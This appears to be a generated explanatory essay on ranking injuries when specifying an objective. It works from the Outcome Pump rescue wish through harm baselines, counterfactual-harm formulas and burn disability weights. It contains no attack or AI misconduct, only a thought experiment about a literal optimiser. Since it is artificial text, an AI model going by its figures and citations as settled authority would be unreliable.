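# Ranking injuries in a wish: how to specify trade-offs between harms of different severity and to different people

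## The rescue wish and the injuries it does not mention

Most instructions leave things unstated. "Get my mother out of the burning building" specifies that she ends up outside, but not whether she or anyone else gets burned. A human rescuer fills such gaps without noticing them. A machine, a written protocol or an imaginary wish-granting device has only what people put into it, so somebody has to specify which injuries are worse, by how much, and whether it matters who suffers them. Work on this problem is scattered across several fields. Decision analysts have methods for weighing unlike consequences, health researchers have scales for the severity of illnesses and injuries, and moral philosophers have long argued about harms to different people. Designers of goals for AI systems now face the same questions.

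The burning building comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay of 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence.

### The Outcome Pump

In the essay, a fire has trapped an elderly woman, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in to rescue her. The child has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. For example, if someone connects the pump to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, it will land heads.

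The pump has no mind and cannot take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern-matching software. The wisher holds up a photograph, uses the software to identify the mother's whole body, and makes the chance of a reset fall as her distance from the centre of the building grows. The gas main then explodes and throws the mother's shattered body into the air. This outcome scores very well because her body is moving rapidly away from the centre.

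As a safeguard, every wish comes with an Emergency Regret Button, which triggers a near-certain reset of any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a flaming beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. The reset applies only if the button is pressed, so it does not rule out a future in which the user dies first.

The natural response is to patch the wish by forbidding outcomes that scatter the building's materials over a large volume, but then the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines the wish growing clause by clause (no explosion, no crumbling walls, no waiting until the fire is out and then fetching the body) and sees no end to the clauses. The wisher objects to the explosion because she foresees that it kills her mother, not because she had a stored rule about explosions. Writing down each bad event separately turns the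 wish into a giant table with an entry for every possible course of events.

She wanted her mother to go on living but asked for distance. She also cared how her mother survived. A rescue that leaves the mother horribly burned ranks below one that leaves her safe and sound. A rescue by a purple monster that terrifies her ranks below a fireman walking her out by a route clear of flames, and above her burning to death. Yudkowsky then asks whether the wisher would give up the family dog for her mother's life (yes, though better not), or one convicted murderer, or two, or every copy of a Bach fugue. He also asks whether it matters if the mother has an illness that will kill her in eighteen months anyway. He leaves most of these questions open and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

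That conclusion is stronger than the example of the burns requires. He argues that nobody can tell beforehand which values will matter in a given course of events. This seems right for a device that can bring about anything, but ranking a handful of injuries in one fire is a smaller task.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay because people were citing it as a failed prediction that machines would struggle to understand what humans want. According to the note, the argument is about the "algorithmic complexity of human values", roughly the length of the shortest full description of what people would judge better and worse. The example deliberately contains no AI. In a later comment he wrote that a system might need 13,333 bits, or yes-or-no answers, or many more, and that the essay leaves open whether people could easily type them in. But the bits have to go into whatever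 steers the system, and a system can predict human judgements well without being steered by them.

Matthew Barnett, who disputes the larger argument Yudkowsky builds on this point, replied that language models have changed the problem. If a model can reliably score how good a state of the world is, a designer can simply point to the model. Yudkowsky answered that such a function might help some approaches but would not reduce the amount of information involved. Their disagreement matters little for ranking burns, because somebody still has to decide whether to accept the model's answer when it compares a burned mother with a burned bystander.

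### Some terms

An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out, including who is injured and how badly. "The mother is outside" describes only one feature, which many outcomes share, so it is not an outcome. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from better to worse, allowing ties. It is complete if it ranks every pair. An *attribute* is one respect in which outcomes differ and receive a score, such as the severity of the mother's burn or her distance from the building. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

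An *optimiser* is anything that searches for or brings about outcomes that score high on a function somebody has given it. That function is its *objective*. The pump and a human planner working to a target are both optimisers.

### How a score becomes odds

The pump reruns events until it gets an outcome that isn't reset. Outcomes with a lower chance of a reset are more likely to stand, but the pump doesn't always select the one with the best score. In the essay's example, a coin flip has a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails. Heads therefore stands 1% of the time it comes up and tails 99% of the time, which shifts the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

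The general rule is short. Write p(X) for the probability of outcome X on a single run without the device, and s(X) for the chance that X stands once it has come up. A run ends in X, for good, with probability p(X) × s(X). Any run that resets starts afresh and favours nothing. So for two outcomes X and Y:

final odds of X to Y = [p(X) / p(Y)] × [s(X) / s(Y)]

Resets multiply the prior odds of two outcomes by the ratio of their chances of standing, so the absolute size of those chances doesn't matter. In another of the essay's examples, a machine produces money, with a 99.999999% chance of a reset if it produces $10 and a 99.99999% chance if it produces $100. Both amounts are nearly always reset, but $100 is ten times as likely to stand. If the machine would produce $10 a thousand times as often as $100 without resets, $10 would still be the final result a hundred times as often.

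Now consider a score with no term for burns. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mother is four times as likely to come out badly burned as unhurt, and that she ends up equally far from the building either way. Both outcomes have the same chance of standing, the second ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4:1 in favour of the bad burns. The wish ties all outcomes that differ only in burns, and their likelihood decides among them. This happens although the wisher is anything but indifferent. If she gives the unhurt rescue a 99% chance of standing and the burned one a 1% chance, the odds become 99:4, or about 25 to 1, in favour of the unhurt rescue. (Under strong optimisation a missing attribute can come out worse than its prior odds, where sacrificing it raises the score.)

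### The objection from ordinary rescues

Readers used this arithmetic to dispute the essay in its comments. They argued that a mild wish ought to be safe, because firefighters get people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. One reader proposed asking that the mother be more than 100 metres away twenty minutes from now, with a 99.9% chance of a reset if she is not.

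Suppose, for illustration, that without the pump firefighters have a one in ten chance of getting her that far, and a blast has a one in a million chance of throwing her that far. Otherwise she stays inside. The rescue and the blast both meet the demand, so the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the blast. It is also about 111 times as likely as her staying inside. Another reader adds that patches do help, because each caveat (uninjured, moving slowly, mentally sound) shifts the odds towards the good solutions, and nuclear bombs and visiting aliens were never likely.

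The objection is sound for a mild score, but it depends on the first ratio in the formula, which a large enough second ratio can outweigh. The essay's wish keeps rewarding extra distance beyond 100 metres. Suppose every additional 25 metres makes an outcome ten times as likely to stand. If the blast would throw a body 300 metres and firefighters would set the woman down at 100 metres, the score favours the blast by a factor of 100 million, and the final odds are 1,000 to 1 for the blast.

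A wish with a rarer target loses the protection in a different way. The reader who proposed the mild wish also describes a bad one, which requires the hundred metres within five seconds and otherwise resets with probability 99.9999%. No firefighter runs that fast, so only violent events can meet the requirement, and the score multiplies their odds against her staying inside by a million. The same reader allows that something similar happens if an ordinary rescue was already extremely unlikely. This limit is awkward because a person with a good chance of an ordinary rescue has less need of a wish.

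Commenters also disputed where the prior odds come from. The odds are presumably physical chances, which need not match what anyone expects. One commenter guessed that a tiny local rise in temperature that sets off a chain reaction might be physically more likely than a fire engine arriving five minutes early. Another pointed out that neurons are very small too, so it might take less to change a fireman's mind. The second commenter also argued that if the pump does draw from such a strange distribution, the machine is more at fault than the wish.

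That seems fair about explosions, but it isn't very reassuring about burns, because fires ordinarily cause them. Base rates protect the mother from freak outcomes, but a pump that drew from normal probabilities and left burns out of its score could still get her out burned most of the time.

### Six ways the fire can end

A case small enough to write out in full makes it easier to see what a ranking must contain. The mother is 75 and has 12 years to live if she survives the fire. A bystander of 30, a stranger to the wisher, stands close to the building and has 50 years to live. The bystander and all the figures here are not in the essay and were added for illustration. The fire can end in six ways.

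| Outcome | Mother | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| A | unhurt | unhurt |
| B | small burn | unhurt |
| C | unhurt | small burn |
| D | large burn | unhurt |
| E | unhurt | large burn |
| F | dies | unhurt |

Six outcomes make fifteen pairs, and nine of them are easy to rank. A is better than the other five. B is better than D, and C is better than E, because a small burn is better than a large one on the same person. B and D are both better than F, assuming death is worse for the mother than the large burn (health researchers use numbers called disability weights to make such comparisons). The remaining pairs are B and C, B and E, C and D, C and F, D and E, and E and F. In each of these, the mother is harmed in one outcome and the bystander in the other.

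Ignoring ties, ten complete orderings agree with all nine easy judgements. One of them ranks the mother's death above a small burn to the bystander, which hardly anyone would accept. Another ranks a large burn to the bystander above a small burn to the mother, which a devoted child might well accept.

A score that covers only the mother's condition also ranks the outcomes, even though nobody chose that ranking. It ties A, C and E at the top and puts B, D and F below them in that order. The bystander's large burn counts for nothing, so the outcome with that burn ranks as better than one in which the mother has a blister.

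One commenter on the essay suggests that hard comparisons matter least. A person who cannot say whether 200 years of life with a 20% chance of a painful death beats 201 years with a 21% chance will not much mind getting the wrong one. This is plausible for choices within a single life, but much less so for the choice between D and E, where the wisher may hesitate for a long time even though two other people have a great deal at stake.

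Even a complete ordering would not be enough for the pump. A ranking is *ordinal* if it gives only the order, such as A is better than B and B is better than D. It is *cardinal* if it also gives the size of the differences, such as the step from B to D is many times as large as the step from A to B. The pump needs these sizes because it combines the score with likelihood. Suppose, ignoring other outcomes, that in this fire B is ten times as likely as A, and D a hundred times as likely. Here are two scores that give the same order.

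| Outcome | Odds without the pump | Chance of standing, first score | Result | Chance of standing, second score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 33% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 33% | 80% | 90% |
| D | 100 | 0.9% | 33% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

With the first score, the mother has a one in three chance of coming out unhurt and a one in three chance of a large burn. With the second, she has a nine in ten chance of a small burn and almost no chance of a large one. A wisher who has said only that A is better than B, and B better than D, has not yet chosen between these scores.

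## Describe the outcomes and decide what counts as a harm

The first step is to list the outcomes the optimiser could reach, which usually outnumber those the wisher has in mind. In the rescue case, each of the two people can end up unhurt, with a small burn, with a large burn or dead, which makes sixteen combinations. The six lettered outcomes leave out ten of these, including all nine in which both people get hurt. Six are enough to show how the comparisons work, but an objective that scored only those six would give no guidance about a rescue that burns both people. If a firefighter might get hurt too, there are 64 combinations.

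Decision analysts break outcomes down into attributes and score those, which avoids having to rank all 64 outcomes one by one. For a burn, the obvious attributes are depth, area, pain, healing time, lasting loss of function, disfigurement and distress. Suppose the small burn in the rescue case is a blistered patch on the forearm that hurts for two weeks and heals completely. The large burn is deep, covers much of the body, takes months to heal, and leaves scars and a stiff hand. A rule for scoring these attributes also covers combinations that nobody thought to list.

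The wisher then needs to check her list of attributes for gaps. She can do this by imagining two outcomes that match on every attribute and asking whether she would mind which one she got. Suppose two burns match in depth, area, pain and healing time, but one is on the face. If she would rather have the other, she has left out disfigurement.

Double counting is harder to spot. Deep burns take longer to heal and more often leave a hand stiff, so a score that adds up depth, healing time and loss of function partly counts the same thing three times. It is usually better to use depth and area to help predict the injury's effects on the person, and to score only those effects. Distress and disfigurement also overlap, because much of the distress may be about the scars.

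People also mistake means for ends. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes fundamental objectives, which a person wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which help achieve something else. In the paper, an "objective" is anything a person wants from a decision, rather than a function that scores outcomes. The wisher can tell the two kinds apart by asking why she wants each thing. She wants her mother far from the building so that the fire can't hurt her, so distance is a means. Scoring distance directly made the Outcome Pump's explosion look so good. The answer can vary from person to person. Some students want knowledge only because it leads to a higher salary, while others enjoy having it.

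### What people leave off their lists

Bond and colleagues also tested how well people can state their own aims. In their first study, 62 MBA students imagined that they had yet to choose a business school and wrote down everything that mattered to the choice. They then read a list of 28 possible aims, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of those they had already written down. On average they ticked 13.6 aims but had written down only 6.0 of them. Of the students, 71% had missed at least one of their five highest-ranked aims, and 10% had missed the top one.

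Lack of effort does not seem to explain this, because students who wrote short lists did not tick more new aims. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked their aims a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 35% had missed their most important aim. The third study followed 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to ask other people, but they still came up with an average of only 6.8 of the 14.8 aims they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed aims 6.8 on average and their own aims 7.4. An extra aim that the researchers added as a check got 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly.

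A master list can suggest concerns that people didn't have before, and a student who ticks "is enjoyable to do" may have taken enjoyment for granted rather than forgotten it. Someone writing an objective still needs to include what she takes for granted, because an optimiser may sacrifice anything the list leaves out. The participants were business students making career choices, so the exact proportions may not carry over to burns. Still, the wisher should write her own list first and then compare it with one by someone else, perhaps a burns nurse.

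### Harmed compared with what?

A complete list of attributes describes the state each person ends up in, but it does not settle whether anyone has *harmed* them. Many rules for doctors and machines use that word, as in "first, do no harm", but philosophers disagree about what it means. Suppose a rescuer burns the mother's arm on a hot door frame while dragging her out of the building, where she would otherwise have died. Has the rescuer harmed her?

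The most popular answer is the counterfactual comparative account. In the standard wording, given by Carlson (2018), an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Without the rescue the mother would be dead, so the rescuer has not harmed her. But the answer changes if the action is pressing her arm against the door frame, because without that she would have come out unburned. Much of the argument about such cases is about which action to imagine away.

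A rival account, which philosophers call the historical account, compares the person with how she was before. Just before the rescuer took hold of her, the mother was trapped but her arm was fine, so in that respect the rescuer has harmed her. But if her well-being at that moment includes her prospects, she is now better off, because she had been about to die. The account also seems to give the wrong answer when someone stops a doctor from treating an existing burn. The patient is no worse off than before, yet most people would say that the person who stopped the doctor harmed her. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the comparison with the past against such counterexamples and combines it with the idea that being badly off can itself be a harm.

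That idea is also the basis of accounts that make no comparison. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's version, in which a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A painful burn plausibly qualifies, so the rescuer has harmed the mother, though with an excellent excuse. Harms to people who remain well off are harder to explain on this kind of account. Someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot has surely harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

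The counterfactual account also has problems. If a falling beam would have burned the same arm a second later, the rescuer's carelessness leaves the mother no worse off, so the account implies that he did not harm her. Philosophers call this preemption. Immerman tries to solve it with a revised version of the account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question being asked. The counterfactual account also implies that someone who keeps a set of golf clubs he might have given away harms the person who would have received them, because she is worse off than she would have been. Hardly anyone would call that harm. Ben Bradley, who raised both problems, concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with notions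 that avoid such problems.

Ranking outcomes doesn't seem to require a definition of harm. The mother surviving with a burned arm is worse than her being unhurt and better than her dying, whichever account of harm is correct. The wisher needs a definition only if her objective bans harming people or adds an extra penalty for it.

### Putting harm into a formula

Some researchers think an objective should contain such a penalty. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A safe treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, so a score based on survival is the same for both treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the safe one because it never kills anyone who would have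 lived without it.

To capture this difference, they compare what happened with what a *default action* would have led to:

harm = sum over all y* of P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual result and U(y) is how good it is for the person. Each y* is a result the default action might have had, and P(y*) is its probability given what actually happened. Because of the "max", only results that would have been better for the person add to the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that death scores 0 for the mother, a burned arm 0.9 and no injury 1. If the default is to leave her inside, she would certainly have died, so the rescuer has done her no harm. If the default is a careful rescue that would have left her uninjured, the harm is 0.1.

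In the medical example, with no treatment as the default, the safe treatment causes no harm. The risky treatment kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues define benefit similarly, counting only the results in which the person would have fared worse under the default. They prove that an action's benefit minus its harm equals its gain in expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities) over the default. The safe treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and the risky one has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both gain 0.3. To break the tie, they subtract the harm again from each treatment's expected utility, multiplied by a number λ that sets how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. With λ = 1, the safe treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7.

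Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this result rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us hold some facts as they actually were, which resolves the case of the falling beam. If we hold fixed that the beam did not burn the mother's arm, her arm would have been fine without the rescuer's mistake, so he harmed her. They also define a stricter kind of harm, which further requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. An automated car that steers its driver into a fence to avoid a more serious crash can therefore harm him, but not in the stricter sense.

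Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a case of Shiffrin's, much like the burned arm, in which a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. If he could only let her drown or save her with a broken arm, he did not harm her. If he could have saved her without breaking it, the verdict depends on the default. He harmed her if the default is coming out uninjured, but not if it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because reasonable people disagree about such cases, but it also means that somebody must choose a default before the definition gives a verdict.

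### Three treatments in a circle

Many researchers use a simpler measure, the number of people who would do worse under one option than under another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that this count can fail to produce a ranking. Their example uses three hypothetical ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. The table lists the possible results from worst to best, with the share of patients who get each. The last three columns give three possible sets of utilities, all consistent with that order.

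| Result | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Utility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TB resistant to strong drugs | – | 1/2 | – | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| TB resistant to weak drugs | – | – | 5/6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latent TB | 5/6 | – | – | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Cured, with side effects | – | 1/2 | – | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Cured, no side effects | – | – | 1/6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

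Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under two treatments, so trials can only put limits on how many patients do better with one than with the other. When strong antibiotics are compared with no treatment, the half of patients they cure do better with them, and so do the sixth who would have died untreated. These two groups may overlap fully, partly or not at all, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics, and the rest do worse. By the same reasoning, between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

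If a patient's results under the different treatments are independent of each other, strong antibiotics beat no treatment for 58% of patients, weak antibiotics beat strong ones for 58%, and no treatment beats weak antibiotics for 69%. Each option loses to another, so counting which treatment does better for more patients cannot identify the best one. Sawant and Stensrud attribute this problem to the count ignoring how large each gain is. Escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea.

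They recommend comparing expected utilities. Each treatment then gets a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. With the first set of utilities, all three treatments score 3.5. With the second, strong antibiotics score 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. The third set reverses that order, with about 6.7 for no treatment, 5.8 for weak antibiotics and 5 for strong. Any order is possible with suitable utilities, so someone must still decide how much worse one result is than another. The method needs less information, though, because a trial can measure each treatment's average without revealing what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

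Defenders of counterfactual harm can reasonably reply that the formula of Richens and colleagues accounts for the size of each loss and, with one fixed default, gives each treatment a single number. No treatment scores 3.5, weak antibiotics 2.8 and strong antibiotics 2.7 if we use the first set of utilities, assume independent results, make no treatment the default and set λ = 1. Even if the default changes to whichever treatment has just won, the circular ranking cannot return, because a treatment can beat the default only if its expected utility is higher.

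They can also point out that expected utility alone still ranks the safe and risky treatments equally. A supporter of expected utility could respond by describing outcomes more fully, so that a death from the drug scores worse than a death from the disease. (Whether causing an injury is worse than allowing one is a separate moral question.) But this scoring would penalise every death from the risky treatment, including the half that would have happened anyway, whereas the harm formula penalises only the other half.

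One drawback of this reply is that, in the tuberculosis example with the first set of utilities, whichever treatment is the default ranks first, because it cannot do harm compared with itself. The formula also relies on facts about individual patients that trials cannot supply. Watching a machine make decisions will not fill that gap either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause.

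### Choosing the baseline in the fire

The default, or baseline, makes a large difference in the rescue case. Suppose that if nobody acts, the mother dies and the spreading fire badly burns the bystander (an outcome outside the original six). In the usual rescue, firefighters bring the mother out unhurt, but the bystander gets a small burn. In the best available rescue, nobody gets hurt.

| Baseline | Outcomes that harm the bystander | Outcomes that harm the mother |
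|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | none | none |
| The usual rescue | E | B, D, F |
| The best available rescue | C, E | B, D, F |

The bystander's large burn in E is the same injury in every row, but it counts as a harm in only two. His small burn in C counts as a harm only when compared with the best available rescue. These results also depend on what the fire would have done to him otherwise. If it would not have hurt him, both C and E harm him compared with doing nothing.

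A wish-granting device could measure harm against the baseline of doing nothing. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) describes a genie that compares every possible action with doing nothing and can guarantee that a wish leaves the village no worse off, as measured by the genie's own overall score. In the fire that spreads, a rescue ending in E would satisfy such a guarantee. The genie offers better protection than that only because it also chooses the least harmful action it can find. An objective that only penalised harm relative to doing nothing would rank all six outcomes equally, including A, where nobody is hurt, and F, where the mother dies.

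Using the usual rescue as the baseline is more demanding, but it excuses whatever people usually do. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a terrible allergic reaction. If the standard drug is the baseline, the doctor has done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural baseline in that case is no treatment, which is reasonable but means choosing the baseline to suit the case.

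Measuring harm against the best available action can instead count too much as harm. Richens and colleagues object that it makes even the safe treatment in their example harmful, because some patients who die on it would have survived on the risky one. Doctors would normally call the safe treatment less effective for those patients, not harmful.

A baseline can also favour one person over another without anyone intending it. Suppose a small burn reduces either person's utility by one unit, so that B and C tie, and the wisher adds an equal penalty for harm to each person (λ = 1). If the baseline is doing nothing, neither burn is a harm and the tie remains. If it is the best available rescue, both burns are harms and each counts as a loss of two units, so B and C still tie. If it is the usual rescue, the mother's burn counts as a loss of two units and the bystander's as a loss of only one,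 because he would have been burned anyway. C then ranks above B, even though the wisher gave both burns the same utility.

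## Put injuries on one scale of severity

The wisher can now describe each burn and choose a baseline to compare it with. She knows that a large burn is worse than a small one and that death is worse than either, but to score the outcomes she also needs to know how much worse. For now the question is only about *severity*, meaning how bad an injury is for the person who has it, whoever that person is.

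Health researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, because governments need to compare conditions that kill people with conditions that don't. They give each state of health a *disability weight*, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A year lived with a weight of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a healthy year lost. Adding the years lost to early death gives a total in *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs. The best-known weights come from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury.

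### From "who is healthier?" to a number

Early rounds of the GBD study took their weights from a panel of health experts. For the 2010 round, the researchers asked the public instead and got answers from 30,230 people in 167 countries. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015), Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues describe this method and repeat it in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

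The researchers first describe each condition in everyday language, in no more than about 70 words. The description covers the main symptoms and what the person has trouble doing. It leaves out the condition's name, because the name of a stigmatised illness might sway people. An invented example for a burn is "has large scars that itch and sometimes hurt, and has trouble gripping things with one hand."

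Respondents then read about two people at a time and say which is healthier. In the European survey, most people answered 15 of these questions. Some versions asked them to imagine that both conditions last for life, and others that both last for a week.

A single answer gives only an order, but the share of people who agree on it gives a distance. The statistical model, a probit regression, assumes that every condition has a position on a line from worse to better health, and that people perceive these positions with some random error. Then

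P(i judged healthier than j) = Φ(hᵢ − hⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the positions of the two conditions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. If people split evenly, the two conditions share a position. If 84% choose the same one, they are one unit apart, and if 98% do, they are two units apart. Suppose 84% judge a person with a small scar healthier than one with large scars, and 84% judge the person with large scars healthier than one who is paralysed. The model then predicts that about 98% would judge the person with the small scar healthier than the paralysed one. The regression finds the positions that best fit all the answers at once.

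This method treats disagreement about which of two conditions is worse as a sign that they are close in severity, and agreement as a sign that they are far apart, which isn't always right. Nearly everyone would say that a person with one scar is healthier than a person with the same scar and a slightly longer one beside it, yet the difference is trivial. Comparing each condition with many others reduces this problem, because the position of the two scars on the scale also has to fit people's answers about broken bones and back pain.

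The positions still have no connection to death. To supply one, the researchers ask people to compare two health programmes. One prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. The other prevents a larger number, N, from getting a condition that lasts for the rest of their lives. If the two programmes do equally good work, then

1,000 × 1 = N × w, so w = 1,000 / N

where w is the disability weight of the condition. The survey uses five values of N, from 1,500 to 10,000, which correspond to weights from 0.67 down to 0.1. In the 2010 round, people answered this question about only 30 conditions. A further regression places the rest between 0 and 1. It works with ln[w / (1 − w)], so a step of a given length towards worse health always multiplies w / (1 − w) by the same factor.

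The long-term weight for small burns, 0.016, depends heavily on the regression. It corresponds to an N of 62,500, far beyond any number in the question, so it depends on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted rather than on answers near that value.

The programme question also worked badly when other researchers tried it on the general public. In the European survey, raising N from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share of people choosing the second programme by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on their education. Haagsma and colleagues think many people answered at random. Respondents to the GBD web survey had chosen to take part, and 93% had higher education, compared with 25% in Europe. In Japan, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) found in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* that about half of respondents chose each programme however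 severe the condition was. Both teams borrowed the GBD study's link to death, so their surveys provide evidence about how injuries compare with each other but no new evidence about how a burn compares with dying.

### The GBD weights for burns

The GBD study divides burns by the share of the body's surface they cover. *Burn Patient Perspectives on Disability Weights and the Philosophy of Disability* (Won, Celie and colleagues, 2023) lists the weights from three rounds.

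| Burn | 2004 | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% of body surface, short term | 0.157 | 0.096 | 0.141 |
| Under 20%, long term | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 20% or more, short term | 0.455 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| 20% or more, long term, treated | 0.255 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| 20% or more, long term, untreated | 0.255 | 0.438 | 0.455 |

For the long-term weights, the dividing line drops to 10% if the burn involves the head, neck, hands or wrists. The short-term weight for smaller burns excludes burns to the lower airways.

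Most of the large changes came between 2004 and 2010, when the study replaced its experts with the public and changed its questions. The long-term weight of a small burn rose ninefold, while that of a treated large burn fell by half. As a result, the ratio of the large burn's weight to the small one's fell from 128 in 2004 to about 8 in 2019. In 2004 a large burn had the same long-term weight with or without treatment, but by 2019 an untreated one counted more than three times as much as a treated one. The later changes were smaller. The GBD researchers added the European answers to their own for the 2013 round, and at least four of the five burn weights had reached their 2019 values by then.

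### Weights from burn patients' own reports

The main alternative is INTEGRIS-burns, which Spronk, Edgar and colleagues (2020), in *Improved and standardized method for assessing years lived with disability after burns*, adapted from a method for injuries in general. They pooled 7,159 questionnaire results from 3,401 adults whom burn centres in Australia and five European countries had treated. The questionnaire, called the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients report no problems, some problems or severe problems with each. (Some had filled in a different questionnaire, so the researchers converted their results.)

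A table of values turns each set of answers into a score, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. A few states score below 0 because people consider them worse than death. The disability weight is the gap between a patient's score and the average for people of the same age and sex. If a patient scores 0.75 and the average is 0.85, the weight is 0.10. Spronk and colleagues averaged these gaps for burns of three sizes at five stages of recovery.

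| Time since the burn | Under 5% of body surface | 5–20% | Over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 0.173 | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| 1–6 months | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.262 |
| 6–12 months | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.231 |
| 1–2 years | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Over 2 years | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.122 |
| Share of patients with lasting disability | 20% | 25% | 39% |

To estimate the total loss, they multiply each weight by the length of its stage, and apply the last weight only to the share of patients with lasting disability. Patients with a burn covering under 5% of the body lose about 0.2 of a healthy year over the first two years. Their average total loss in Australia was 0.65 of a healthy year, so roughly 70% of it came from lasting disability in the fifth of patients who never fully recover.

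The two scales differ partly because they group burns differently. A burn covering 12% of the body, including the hands, gets the GBD study's long-term weight for large burns, which is 0.135 with treatment. INTEGRIS-burns puts the same burn in its middle group, with a weight of 0.099. Spronk and colleagues left body part out of the INTEGRIS-burns groups because they found no convincing evidence that it improved the grouping. A burn covering 2% of the forearm has a long-term weight of 0.016 on the GBD scale and 0.046 on INTEGRIS-burns. The GBD weight is much lower even though it also applies to burns several times that size.

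The GBD and INTEGRIS-burns weights also measure different things. GBD respondents read a short description and judge how healthy the person sounds, whereas burn patients report on their own health. INTEGRIS-burns counts a disability as permanent only after two years, compared with one year in earlier methods, because scars and distress often keep changing after the first year. Its patients all had access to specialist care in rich countries, so it has no equivalent of the GBD weight for an untreated large burn.

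The methods differ most on how many people have lasting problems. According to Spronk and colleagues, the GBD study assumes that, on average, 50% of people with burns covering less than 20% of the body have long-term disability, but only 22% of those with larger burns. In a later study, *The burden of disease of fatal and non-fatal burn injuries* (2023), Spronk, van Baar and colleagues call this implausible, which seems right. In their own estimates, the share with lasting disability rises with the size of the burn. But they count a patient as having lasting disability if, after two years, the patient reports a severe problem of any kind, or milder problems with both pain and mood. They do not check whether the burn caused these problems, so some of the patients may have had back pain and low mood anyway.

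The INTEGRIS-burns data also have limitations. Patients who recover well tend to stop coming to appointments, which may be why the weight for the smallest burns rises in the second year. In the first month, patients with burns under 5% had an average weight of 0.298 in the European data and 0.141 in the Australian data. The long-term weights come from only 509 results, all from Europe.

The patients described their own condition, but nobody asked them how bad it was to live with their scars compared with dying. The table that converts their answers into scores reflects the preferences of the British public.

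### Asking how bad one burn is

Researchers can ask that question directly in several ways. Suppose someone has a stiff hand and itchy scars over a quarter of their body, and will have both for life.

In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between keeping the scars and having an operation that either restores full health or kills them at once. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens at a 90% chance of a cure, the weight is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Someone who dislikes gambling with their life will turn down good odds, so the weight partly measures their attitude to risk. Small burns are also hard to measure this way, because a weight of 0.016 means accepting a 1.6% risk of death to get rid of a scar.

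A *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life: "Would you rather live ten years with these scars, or nine years in full health?" If someone considers ten years with the scars as good as 8.65 healthy years, the weight is 1 − 8.65/10 = 0.135. The British values for the EQ-5D came from questions like this. The answers partly depend on how much people care about years far in the future.

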